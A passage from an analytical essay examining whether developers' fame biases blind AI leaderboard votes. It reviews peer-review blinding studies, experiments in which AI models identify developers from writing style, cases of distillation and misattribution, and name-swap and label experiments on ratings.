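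Hiding the names may have helped reviewers identify weak papers. The papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 later received fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and Sun and colleagues point out that double-blind review might instead be harsher on unusual ideas, which take longer to attract citations.

They also found that prestige was less strongly linked to acceptance after ICLR replaced its ten-point rating scale with four possible scores in 2020. With fewer scores, a reviewer has less opportunity to give a respected author a small extra reward. Arena's voters also have only four options, but a slight preference can still decide a vote when two answers seem equally good.

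### How reviewers find out who wrote a paper

Many authors post a preprint, a version of their paper that carries their names, online before reviewers have judged it. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) studied how much this undermines double-blind review at two computing conferences in 2021, ICML (machine learning) and the smaller EC (economics and computation).

In an anonymous survey, 36% of respondents at ICML and 42% at EC said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers responded, compared with 51% of EC's, and those who had broken the spirit of the rules may have been less willing to respond. The percentages count reviewers who searched for at least one of their assigned papers, so the share of reviews affected could be much lower.

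Rastogi and colleagues then measured how often people in the relevant field had seen preprints without searching for them. They asked reviewers whether they had already seen particular papers outside the reviewing process, and compared the answers with the rank of the authors' best-ranked institution.

| Conference | Seen, institution in the top 10 ranks | Seen, other institutions | Correlation between rank and visibility |
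|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2021 | 10.9% | 7.2% | 0.06 |
| EC 2021 | 21.9% | 18.3% | 0.05 |

These correlations are tiny on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the one for EC was not statistically significant. An institution's rank therefore barely predicts whether a given reviewer has come across its paper. Even for papers from ICML's top institutions, 89% of the answers came from people who had not seen the preprint.

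A weak correlation between rank and visibility doesn't prove that prestige has little influence, though. Suppose reviewers had seen 10% of papers from every institution. The correlation would be zero, but prestigious authors would still benefit in that 10% of cases, because recognising their names would raise reviewers' opinions of their papers. Recognition wouldn't help other authors, and might even hurt them.

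Acceptance decisions are a more direct test of whether preprints let prestige influence blind review. If preprints do, institutional rank should correlate more strongly with acceptance among papers that have them. At ICML the correlation was slightly weaker for those papers, at 0.11 compared with 0.16 for papers without preprints. Authors choose whether to post preprints, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison shows no sign that preprints gave prestigious institutions a large advantage.

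*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports a stronger effect for a few institutions. At ICLR 2020, papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell were significantly more likely to be accepted if a preprint was visible during review, even at the same average reviewer score. This extra advantage must therefore have arisen when the organisers made the final decisions, or from differences between papers that the scores did not reflect. The other top-ten universities showed no significant advantage, so the pattern may also partly reflect the choice of which three to group together.

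Reviewers can also work out the authors from the paper itself. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) invited reviewers at three software conferences (ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI) to name an author if they thought they knew one. Between 70% and 86% of reviews contained no guess. When reviewers guessed, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Of all reviews, 10% to 26% contained a correct guess.

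Because several people review each paper, the share of papers with at least one reviewer who correctly guessed an author was higher: 25% at ASE, 50% at OOPSLA and 44% at PLDI. Reviewers who described themselves as experts guessed more often than others but were generally no more accurate. At ASE the most common clue was the paper's topic, followed by references to the authors' earlier work, data or code. Committee members also told the organisers that they had been sure a colleague wrote a paper and later learned they were wrong.

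Other surveys give higher figures. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) analysed 451 reviews from ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference. Reviewers said they knew the authors in 110 cases and could make a reasonable guess in another 87, together 44% of the reviews. Shah didn't check whether the guesses were right. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* describes an older trial at a medical journal, where blinding worked for 73% of reviewers.

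Recognising an author is not the same as favouring one. Le Goues and colleagues compared the acceptance rates of papers according to what reviewers had guessed:

| Papers with | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guesses | 21.2% | 20.7% | 6.8% |
| At least one correct guess | 22.0% | 31.6% | 22.3% |
| Only wrong guesses | 23.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

At PLDI, papers did much better when a reviewer guessed who wrote them, and it made no difference whether the guess was right. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers who liked a paper were more inclined to attribute it to a researcher they knew. If so, they judged the paper before they guessed who wrote it. But the results would look the same if reviewers tended to guess well-known people and then rated the paper higher because of the name, even when the guess was wrong. Better papers may also have received more reviews, so there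 were more chances for someone to guess. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record the guess before the reviewer formed an opinion, or vary the name at random.

At ITCS, reviewers submitted a blind review, then saw the authors' names and could change their scores. They changed the overall score in only 7.1% of reviews, and the changes had no detectable relationship with the rank of the authors' institutions (a correlation of 0.02). A name may matter less once a reviewer has committed to a judgment. Theoretical computer science may also be unusual because it relies on proofs, for which Heesen expects reputation to matter little.

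### Why the measured differences are lower bounds

Most of these experiments compare reviewers who see the authors' names with reviewers who don't. If some reviewers in the second group know who wrote the paper anyway, the difference between the groups understates the effect of knowing the authors' names.

Suppose seeing a famous name changes the log-odds of a favourable rating by *n*, and a fraction *q* of the double-blind reviewers recognise the author. If recognising an author has the same effect as reading the name, the double-blind ratings already contain an average boost of about *qn*. The measured gap *G* between the two groups is what remains:

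*G* = *n* − *qn* = *n* (1 − *q*)

The gap leaves out *qn*, the bias that leaks into the double-blind ratings. An experiment that compares ratings with names shown and names hidden therefore measures only the bias that hiding the names removed.

The effect of famous authors at WSDM was 0.49 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of 1.63). Tomkins and colleagues didn't report how many double-blind reviewers recognised the authors, so the shares below are assumptions.

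| Share of double-blind reviewers who recognise the author | Measured gap | Implied name effect | Implied odds multiplier | Leakage in double-blind ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| 54% | 0.49 | 1.07 | 2.9 | 0.58 |

The last row uses the recognition rate from a trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*. For three years, the journal randomly assigned every research paper it received, about 3,700, to single-blind or double-blind review. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, reports that about 60% of the double-blind reviewers knew or suspected who the authors were, and that 90% of their guesses were at least partly correct. Roughly 54% of the double-blind reviewers therefore identified the authors at least partly correctly.

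*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) reports that when names were visible, authors from richer countries received higher ratings and more invitations to revise their papers. When names were hidden, authors from richer and poorer countries had similar results. Hiding the names removed most of the difference even though more than half of the reviewers in the trial could guess the authors, which critics often say makes double-blind review pointless.

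The formula would put the full name effect in this trial at about twice the measured gap. But if the double-blind reviewers had shown half of the bias, their ratings should still have clearly favored richer countries, and Fox's team saw little sign of this. Suspecting who wrote a paper may influence reviewers less than seeing the name. In that case, leakage is smaller than *qn*, and the measured gap is closer to the true name effect.

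For the same reason, a result of zero is ambiguous. If every double-blind reviewer recognised the authors, the gap would be zero however strong the name effect was. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal in Blank's study, later gave up double-blind review, partly because it found authors' identities too hard to hide.

Several things can make a measured gap too large. Reviewers who mistake a famous author's anonymous paper for a beginner's may mark it down, which widens the gap. Letting authors choose whether to hide their names can also widen it. Fox notes that authors from richer countries are less likely to choose anonymity, and reviewers may come to read a missing name as a sign of low status. The noisy quality scores at WSDM could also have inflated its estimates. So although imperfect hiding reduces the measured gap, a particular estimate isn't necessarily too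 low.

### From papers to AI outputs

A person voting on AI outputs has fewer ways to discover who made them than a peer reviewer does. The voter can't search for a preprint of an answer that a model wrote a few seconds ago. The topic doesn't help identify the developer, because both models are answering the same request. Answers also don't usually cite their developer's previous work. In peer review, Tomkins and colleagues report, a program from 2003 could identify a scientific paper's authors 40–50% of the time from its citations alone.

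When developers' names are hidden, the remaining clues to who made an AI output are mostly stylistic. Scientific papers also have recognisable styles, and *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that AI models can use the consistent ways in which even little-known authors frame problems to identify them. But human reviewers see most authors' work only occasionally, while regular Arena users constantly see outputs from the same few developers. Recognition rates from peer review could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how often users recognise the developer of an AI output.

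There is more reason to expect name effects to carry over to Arena votes, since reviewers and voters both judge work whose quality is hard to check. The largest multiplier at WSDM was for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which now develop AI models. If a name effect of 0.49 applied to Arena votes, and voters recognised a famous developer in a quarter of them, the leakage would be 0.12, or about 21 Elo points. But the reviewers at WSDM were specialists deciding whether to accept a colleague's paper, and Arena voters choosing between two chatbot answers may care much less about who made them.

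Another difference is that a reviewer may spend hours on a paper, while a voter can choose between two short answers in seconds. A hurried voter might rely more on a familiar style, or might never wonder where the answer came from. The closest match among the peer-review experiments is by Nielsen and colleagues, whose participants read a short text with nothing at stake and showed almost no bias. But they had to spend at least two and a half minutes on the survey, and they saw only a university's name, not that of a product they might use every day.

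An effect that is negligible in peer review can matter on a leaderboard. A paper usually gets three or four reviews, so disagreement among reviewers hides a small bias. A leaderboard collects thousands of votes for each model, which leaves far less random variation to hide it. When Nielsen and colleagues asked participants whether they would read the full paper or include it in a conference, the confidence intervals still allowed for an odds multiplier of up to 1.35. That is a small effect for a single abstract, but on Arena, if every voter recognised the developer, it would be worth about 52 points, slightly more than the gap between first and twentieth place.

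## Whether raters can recognise the developer from the output

Prestige can affect a blind rating only if raters have some idea who made the output. The best AI models can now get some idea from the text alone when the developer is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but they also often credit Anthropic and OpenAI with other developers' work. Researchers have tested people far less, and in the few small tests, people did only somewhat better than chance.

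### What gives a developer away

The most obvious cue is an answer in which the model names itself or its developer, but many other cues remain after the names are removed. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* had experts rate three models' answers to parents' questions about a childhood blood disorder. It warns that reviewers could still infer the model from "response style, length, formatting, or recurrent phrasing", and so claims only to have hidden the models' names. Each model also kept the same code letter for all 40 questions, so a reviewer who decided early that "A" was ChatGPT could have kept that belief throughout the study.

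Punctuation and tone can also be distinctive. Refusals can be too, because developers set different rules about what their models should decline and train them to word their refusals differently.

A single style cue rarely identifies the developer. Suppose a voter knows that either OpenAI or Google wrote an answer and has no other clue. If OpenAI's models put tables in 35% of their answers and Google's in 24%, in line with Caoui's figures, an answer with a table is about 1.5 times (35/24) as likely to be OpenAI's as Google's, which gives a 59% chance that OpenAI wrote it. Three independent cues of that strength, all pointing to OpenAI, would give odds of about 3 to 1, or 76%. A voter could therefore become fairly confident from several weak cues, but only if they knew each developer's habits.

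### How well AI models recognise developers

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected 2,542 English texts by 34 AI models from 11 developers. The models came out between September 2024 and October 2026. Each wrote short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, using the same 25 prompts for each kind of text. Desai and colleagues then asked five AI models, which they call detectors, to identify the model behind every text. The detectors had no web access, no writing samples to compare and no list of candidates. They had to list their observations, with quotations, before naming a developer and model.

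| Detector | Right developer, all texts | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% |

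Fable made two mistakes on 973 texts from the three famous developers. It did no better on Anthropic's texts than on the others, so it wasn't just recognising its own writing. The two weakest detectors mostly gave the same answers whatever the text. Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of texts, and DeepSeek did so for 99%. Sol therefore identified 83% of OpenAI's texts, but it was right only 14% of the time when it named OpenAI.

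The strong results held across languages and for newer models. Opus identified the three famous developers in 98% of opinion pieces written in seven other languages. It also recognised 95% of Sol's texts and 99% of Argon's, although both models came out after Opus, so a developer's style seems to last from one version to the next. Detectors were much worse at naming the exact model, but this hardly matters for prestige, which belongs mainly to the developer. Fable named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

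The results may not carry over to chatbot answers. The median news article had 874 words and the median story about 2,000, and a short answer gives a detector less text to judge. Only 29 of the texts from the three famous developers had fewer than 500 words, though Fable and Opus identified all 29. Chatbot answers also contain cues that stories lack, such as tables, bullet points and offers of further help.

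AI models designed for other purposes can recognise developers without special training. A trained classifier distinguished ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 97% accuracy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*.

### What the detectors noticed

Desai and colleagues sorted the detectors' observations into recurring traits and kept those that a detector cited much more often for one developer than for any other. The three best detectors described the famous developers in similar terms:

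| Developer | Content and tone | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedges its claims, points out missing evidence and likes aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the final "and" in a list |
| Anthropic | Treats opposing views charitably, uses dry wit and ends quietly | Spaces around dashes |
| Google | Piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and invents named sources in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

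These profiles come from the detectors' explanations of their own answers. An AI model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't identify the real cause of its answer, so the profiles may leave out the traits that mattered most. Some of the traits also affect quality. A rater has good reason to mark down an article for invented sources, whether or not they make the rater think of Google.

### When a lesser-known developer's work passes for a famous one's

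Fable attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, but Anthropic's models had written only 297 of them (51%). When it named OpenAI, it was right 39% of the time. In most of the errors, it attributed texts by xAI, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot to one of these two companies.

Fable could recognise some of these developers' earlier models, but not their latest:

| Developer | Earlier model | Fable named the right developer | Later model | Fable named the right developer | Usual wrong answer for the later model |
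|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 93% | Kimi K3 | 0% | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B | 89% | Qwen3.8 27B | 1% | OpenAI |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 | 26% | GLM-5.3 | 0% | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | 7% | M3.1 Flash | 0% | OpenAI |

One explanation is that the newer models picked up a famous model's style through distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. A model trained this way may pick up writing habits as well as abilities. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory in which US government agencies report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also cite Anthropic's report that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign to extract outputs from Claude in June and July 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August.

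The other explanation is that a detector defaults to a famous name when it can't identify the real source. In an extreme case, *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. On texts of about 100 words, 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts.

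Both explanations seem to be true, for different models. Fable recognised Moonshot's style well enough to identify 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts, so its failure on Kimi K3 suggests that the style changed. The three best detectors also found the same dry wit in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as in Claude. But they found few of Claude's distinguishing traits in most of the other texts they misattributed to it. Opus attributed 88% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude on this weaker evidence, so it seems to have defaulted to a familiar name.

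Desai and colleagues checked the detectors against a method that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgment. They compared how often each model used the 150 most common words, along with 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. On their scale, zero means identical style, and two random halves of one model's own texts differ by about 0.2. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, except for Qwen3.8 27B, were 0.21–0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, while their predecessors were at least 0.27 away. Kimi K3 was almost as close to a Claude model as two halves of one model's texts are to each other.

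This similarity might have arisen because many recent models now write in the same dense prose. Desai and colleagues therefore removed the part of each measurement that density could predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to Claude, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to GPT.

Misattribution changes which developers gain from leakage. Suppose an AI judge forms the same beliefs as Fable, and the name effect is 0.30 when it believes Anthropic made an output and zero for other developers. Claude's unfair advantage over Kimi K3 is then at most about 5 Elo points, because the judge attributes both models' outputs to Anthropic. Its advantage over Mistral Large 3, which Fable attributed to Mistral 92% of the time, is at least 47 points. A developer loses most when its style is recognisable as its own and its name is less famous.

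### Recognition follows fame

Desai and colleagues think the detectors are best at recognising the writers who appear most often in their training data. A popular model leaves more text on the web, so newer models learn more about how it writes. The detectors showed the same pattern when asked to name human authors. Fable identified 4% of new stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books, and every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

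Famous developers benefit more from leakage if raters both recognise them more often and respond more strongly to their names. Suppose raters recognise a famous developer in 99% of votes and a lesser-known one in 35%, and the effect of recognition is 0.30 for the famous developer and 0.15 for the other. Leakage is then 0.99 × 0.30, or about 0.30, for the famous developer and 0.35 × 0.15, or about 0.05, for the other. The famous developer's gain is nearly six times as large, although the effect of its name is only twice as large.

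However, fame and recognition are only loosely linked. xAI is well known, but Fable recognised only 5% of the texts by its Grok 4.7 and attributed most of the rest to OpenAI. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, testified that the company had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Fable recognised Mistral's texts far more often, although Mistral is less famous. To recognise a developer, a detector needs to have seen its outputs, and the developer's current model has to sound like its earlier ones.

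### Models that misstate their own identity

A model that names its developer can also mislead a rater, because some models give the wrong name. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey that put questions such as "What is your name?" to 102 models in English and Chinese. At least once, 38 of them identified as a different model without being led towards another name. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so most often, at 77%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 39%. Models from famous developers also made this mistake. In Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one answer and said in another that DeepSeek had developed it.

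These rates probably overstate what a rater would see, because the survey counted names in the models' reasoning as well as in their answers, and it used no system prompt, the hidden instructions in which a developer can tell a model its name. But Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi", and a filter for attempts to extract a model's identity could miss a greeting like that.

The survey suggests that models call themselves by another model's name for the same two reasons that their style is misattributed. A model trained on Claude's outputs may learn Claude's name from them, and a model with no clear identity may adopt the identity of the AI assistant it has read most about. But a model that uses another model's name may still have a recognisable style of its own. Kimi K2.5 often called itself Claude, yet Fable attributed 93% of Kimi's stories, articles and opinion pieces to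 Moonshot. A rater would credit Anthropic if they believed Kimi's claim to be Claude, but might not if they went by its style.

### Whether people can recognise developers

No known study has asked a large group of ordinary users to name the developer behind a chatbot's answer. The closest test is in Ozcan and Allaf (2026), *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, in which three orthodontists scored answers from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the models' names hidden. Each orthodontist then saw 30 of the answers again and, for each one, either chose which of the three models had written it or said they were unsure. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

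Ozcan and Allaf conclude that the blinding held, but their test was too small to establish that. All three orthodontists did slightly better than chance. With about 30 guesses each, the margin of error on each result is nearly 18 percentage points, so the results are compatible with both pure guessing and substantial recognition.

The orthodontists had at least one strong cue, since Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as many as those of the other two models. Length could help them tell the answers apart, but it would reveal the developer only to someone who knew that Gemini tends to write long answers.

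Even weak recognition could affect a close leaderboard. Suppose voters recognise a famous developer's answers 42% of the time and wrongly credit it with a rival's answers 29% of the time. If believing that an answer came from the famous developer raises its log-odds of winning by 0.30, the difference of 13 percentage points gives that developer an advantage of 0.04 in log-odds, or about 7 Elo points. This assumes that voters guess which developer produced each answer and treat their guesses as beliefs. If they don't guess, this advantage doesn't exist.

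The Carnegie Mellon researchers who trained the classifier also tried the task themselves. They told only two models apart, with 60–70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They studied differences between AI models, so most voters would probably do worse, though someone who used one of the two models every day might do better.

Larger studies have tested an easier task, telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) used a website called JudgeGPT to have 1,054 participants rate short news texts on a scale from certainly machine-written to certainly human-written. On average, participants rated texts from all six models tested close to the middle, and gave human texts similar scores.

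This is weak evidence about whether raters can recognise the developer. Participants never had to choose between GPT-4 and Llama, and they might have noticed differences in style that the scale couldn't record. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, leaving few human ones for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts would have produced at least 5,270 judgments, not the 2,318 in the analysis. People do much better in some settings. The annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?* nearly always picked out the AI answer when they saw it beside a real one. Arena's voters also see two answers at once, which makes differences in style easier to notice.

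Experts can sometimes recognise a type of AI system almost perfectly. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared ordinary models with a system that looked up medical guidelines before answering. That system cited sources in 89% of its answers, so the researchers deleted the citations from all the answers before three experts rated them. The experts still identified which answers had used the guidelines in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

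The experts were scoring these answers for a second time, so they may have remembered some. The researchers also suspect that answers written with access to the guidelines were more complete and better grounded. If so, the cue was the quality of the answers, and removing it would have made them worse. Raters could recognise a developer in the same way if it were known for unusually thorough answers.

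### Learning from the names Arena reveals

When Arena reveals the models' names, a voter who guessed finds out whether the guess was right. The orthodontists had no such feedback while they were scoring. The feedback should also correct some mistakes, since a voter who takes Kimi K3 for Claude learns that another developer's model can sound like Claude.

No known study has measured whether Arena's voters improve with practice. Loth and colleagues found that participants' accuracy at telling human from machine text rose over the first 15–20 judgments and fell after about 30, a decline the researchers attribute to fatigue. But accuracy was near chance overall, so the early rise can't have been large.

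Most people who use Arena probably vote too seldom to learn much there about recognising developers. Even if this month's 10 million users had cast all 82 million of the site's votes, they would have averaged about eight each. Each vote reveals two names, so the average user would have seen about 16 labelled answers, spread over many models. A small group of frequent voters could learn far more, and they would also cast a disproportionate share of the votes.

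Everyday use is likely to teach people more. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day learns how it writes without trying, and Opus's success with models newer than itself suggests that such knowledge stays useful when a new version comes out. This would make popular developers easier to recognise, because few people have spent months with a model from Cohere or Zhipu. It may also lead people to guess a familiar name when they are unsure, as AI models do, so a voter who knows only ChatGPT might think of it whenever an answer sounds like a chatbot.

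### Guessing when asked and wondering unprompted

Desai and colleagues asked their detectors who wrote each text, and Ozcan and Allaf asked their orthodontists the same. Leaderboard raters instead judge which answer is better, and they may never think about the developer, even if they could identify it when asked.

AI judges don't seem to need elaborate instructions to recognise the source of a text. Desai and colleagues tried several prompts on the simpler task of telling human prose from AI prose. Sol was right 88.3% of the time when they just asked the question and 89.8% when they also gave it definitions and made it set out its evidence. But even the simplest prompt asked about authorship, so the comparison doesn't show whether a judge uses signs of authorship when it is only choosing the better answer.

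A little evidence suggests that human experts don't think much about the source. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three cancer specialists rated answers from five models. They knew that different AI systems had written the answers, but the researchers had removed the models' names and standardised the layout. None of the specialists reported recognising or suspecting a particular model. Doctors judging treatment advice for a blood cancer may be less curious about the source than Arena's voters, who come to the site to compare AI models and will soon see the names. The specialists might also have had suspicions that they forgot or didn't think worth mentioning.

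Raters who recognise the source may still ignore it. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) asked therapists and users of therapy to rate answers written by human therapists and by AI models. Participants could tell the two kinds of answer apart well above chance, but those who could didn't give significantly different ratings from those who couldn't. The estimated difference was −0.22 in log-odds (95% confidence interval about −0.62 to 0.17), so the study could have missed an effect large enough to matter on a leaderboard.

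## Whether developers' names change people's ratings

The most direct way to measure a name effect is a name swap, an experiment that puts different developers' names on the same output. If raters who believe OpenAI wrote an answer score it higher than raters who believe an obscure company did, the name must be responsible, because nothing else differs. No known study has done this with people rating AI outputs. Researchers have swapped the names shown to AI judges, as in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), and to peer reviewers, as when Huber and colleagues put a Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper.

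Some experiments kept the AI model the same and changed something close to the developer's name, such as the model's description or country of origin. They are better evidence than AI Prompt Race's blog post *AI Blind Test*, which asserts that "brand matters more than output" but describes a vote with every name removed, which can't show what adding a name would do.

### Telling people that a model is better or worse

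In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) changed what people believed about well-known AI models. They recruited 162 online workers in the United States and gave each person one of six models, three of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Participants used their model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

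Participants saw an introductory page with the model's name, its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of participants. Another third saw a page for a better model than the one they would use, such as GPT-5 when they would get GPT-3.5, and the rest saw a page for a worse one.

Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group rated it at 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much ratings vary from person to person). The oversold group rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 and the undersold group rated them at 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations.

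The paper's description of the procedure puts these ratings before the introductory page, in which case the page couldn't have caused the gap in perceived intelligence. But the rest of the paper treats the ratings as reactions to the page, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand experiments. The description of the procedure is therefore probably badly worded.

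After the three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, though the main text gives no figure for what remained. The remaining gap is striking because the oversold group had worse models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two-thirds of the oversold participants used the weakest model and two-thirds of the undersold participants used the strongest.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored. Better models led to better work, but participants whose work scored higher did not raise their opinion of the model any more than the others did. Opinions rose when participants felt the model had exceeded their expectations and fell when it disappointed them. Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as they measure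 the model.

That conclusion is too strong. GPT-5's scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3), and such a noisy measure of quality could easily fail to show a real link between quality and opinion. Asking whether a model exceeded expectations is also close to asking for an opinion of the model, so the agreement between the two answers isn't surprising. And Arena's official rankings count only blind votes.

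The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a developer's name, because it swapped GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 but never GPT with Claude, and the page gave capability scores as well as a name. The researchers say that the reputations of particular models remain untested. People learn less from a developer's name than from a scorecard, so the name would probably change their expectations less.

Two findings are still useful for thinking about Arena. The descriptions affected frequent chatbot users no less than infrequent ones, although a sample of 162 participants is a weak test of this. The descriptions also had the largest effect on the acronym task, where quality is largely a matter of taste. But that task always came last, so the effect may have been larger there because it grew over time.

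### Star ratings on a model with an invented name

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two AI models, both called GREGALE rather than by a real brand name. One had five stars for performance and the other had three, but both were GPT-4o mini.

Almost everyone who saw only the star ratings chose the five-star model. A second group of 173 people also saw energy grades, which were much better for the three-star model, and 68 of them chose that model. Those 68 reported lower satisfaction than the 105 who chose the five-star model (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). If we picked one of the 68 and one of the 105 at random, the five-star user would have given the higher quality rating about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

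Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, so those who chose different models may have differed from the start. The energy grades had more influence on people who cared more about the environment. Such people might also be more critical of AI and have given any chatbot a lower rating. Klesel and Messer left the stars-only group out of this comparison to reduce the problem, but the remaining participants had still chosen their own model. If the researchers had assigned the stars at random, the comparison would show the stars' effect.

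### A name swap with search engines

*The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance* (Jansen, Zhang and Schultz, 2008) is the closest thing to a name swap between technology companies. The researchers took Google's results for four searches, removed everything that identified Google, and placed the same results under the logos of Google, Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and AI2RS, a search engine they had built. Then 32 students judged how relevant the links were.

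| Name on the results page | Average relevance, all links | Average relevance, links opened during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Google | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| MSN | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| AI2RS (unknown) | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The researchers emphasise the 25% difference between Yahoo and AI2RS, but they found no significant difference between the names in their own test. Each combination of name and search had only about eight judges, and the ratings varied widely between searches. Judges rated the results under Google's name by far the most relevant for one search and the least relevant for the other three.

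The order of the famous names also depends on which links we count, with Yahoo first in one column and MSN first in the other. The unknown name is last in both. We would expect this pattern if people rated any company they had heard of slightly higher, though with so few students it could be chance. Google was the most popular search engine, with 31 of the 32 students saying they used it, but it didn't get the best ratings.

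### American and Chinese AI

A developer's name often tells people which country it comes from, and researchers have varied the stated country while keeping the model the same. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Half read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, developed by an American company, and the other half read that it was ZhengheAI, developed by a Chinese company. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's view.

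The chatbot shifted people's agreement by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and its supposed nationality made no significant difference. The researchers excluded the 40 people who couldn't remember the chatbot's name or country, so inattention doesn't explain the lack of a difference. The transcripts also didn't show people arguing more with the Chinese chatbot.

In ratings made before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese chatbot less to be honest and to care about its users, by 0.26 standard deviations. But they trusted it just as much to do its job well, which is closer to what a leaderboard vote measures. After the debate, they rated the two chatbots as about equally objective.

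Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences in persuasion larger than about 0.28 standard deviations. A shift of that size in ratings would equal roughly 55 Elo points, so a psychology study could find "no effect" and still miss a difference that would be large on a leaderboard. The companies were also fictional, and Americans may have stronger feelings about DeepSeek, which they have read about in the news, than about a company they have just heard of.

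Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, found in an online experiment with 139 responses that how credible people found a flagged news story depended on whether the AI fact-checker came from the United States or China. Part of the effect came through how credible they found the fact-checker itself, and its strength varied with how involved they felt in the issue. People who knew more about AI were not significantly less affected.

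The two experiments may have had different results because a person in a debate can weigh the chatbot's arguments, whereas someone reading a flagged news story has to take the flag on trust. This fits Heesen's point that reputation matters more when work is hard to check. If this is right, a developer's name should matter less for an answer that includes its reasoning than for one that just states a fact. But the fact-checking experiment was small, and it measured belief in the news, not the quality of the AI's work.

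National feeling can also lead people to prefer a Chinese chatbot. In interviews with people in China for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, one person preferred Doubao because it seemed to respect where they came from. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep personal information from the US government, but complained about university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. The student was worried about privacy, and someone who distrusts a company with personal information may still think its chatbot writes good answers.

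### Labels that say a person or an AI wrote the text

Researchers have swapped human and AI labels much more often than company labels. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. Then 556 people chose which passage in a pair better matched the intended style.

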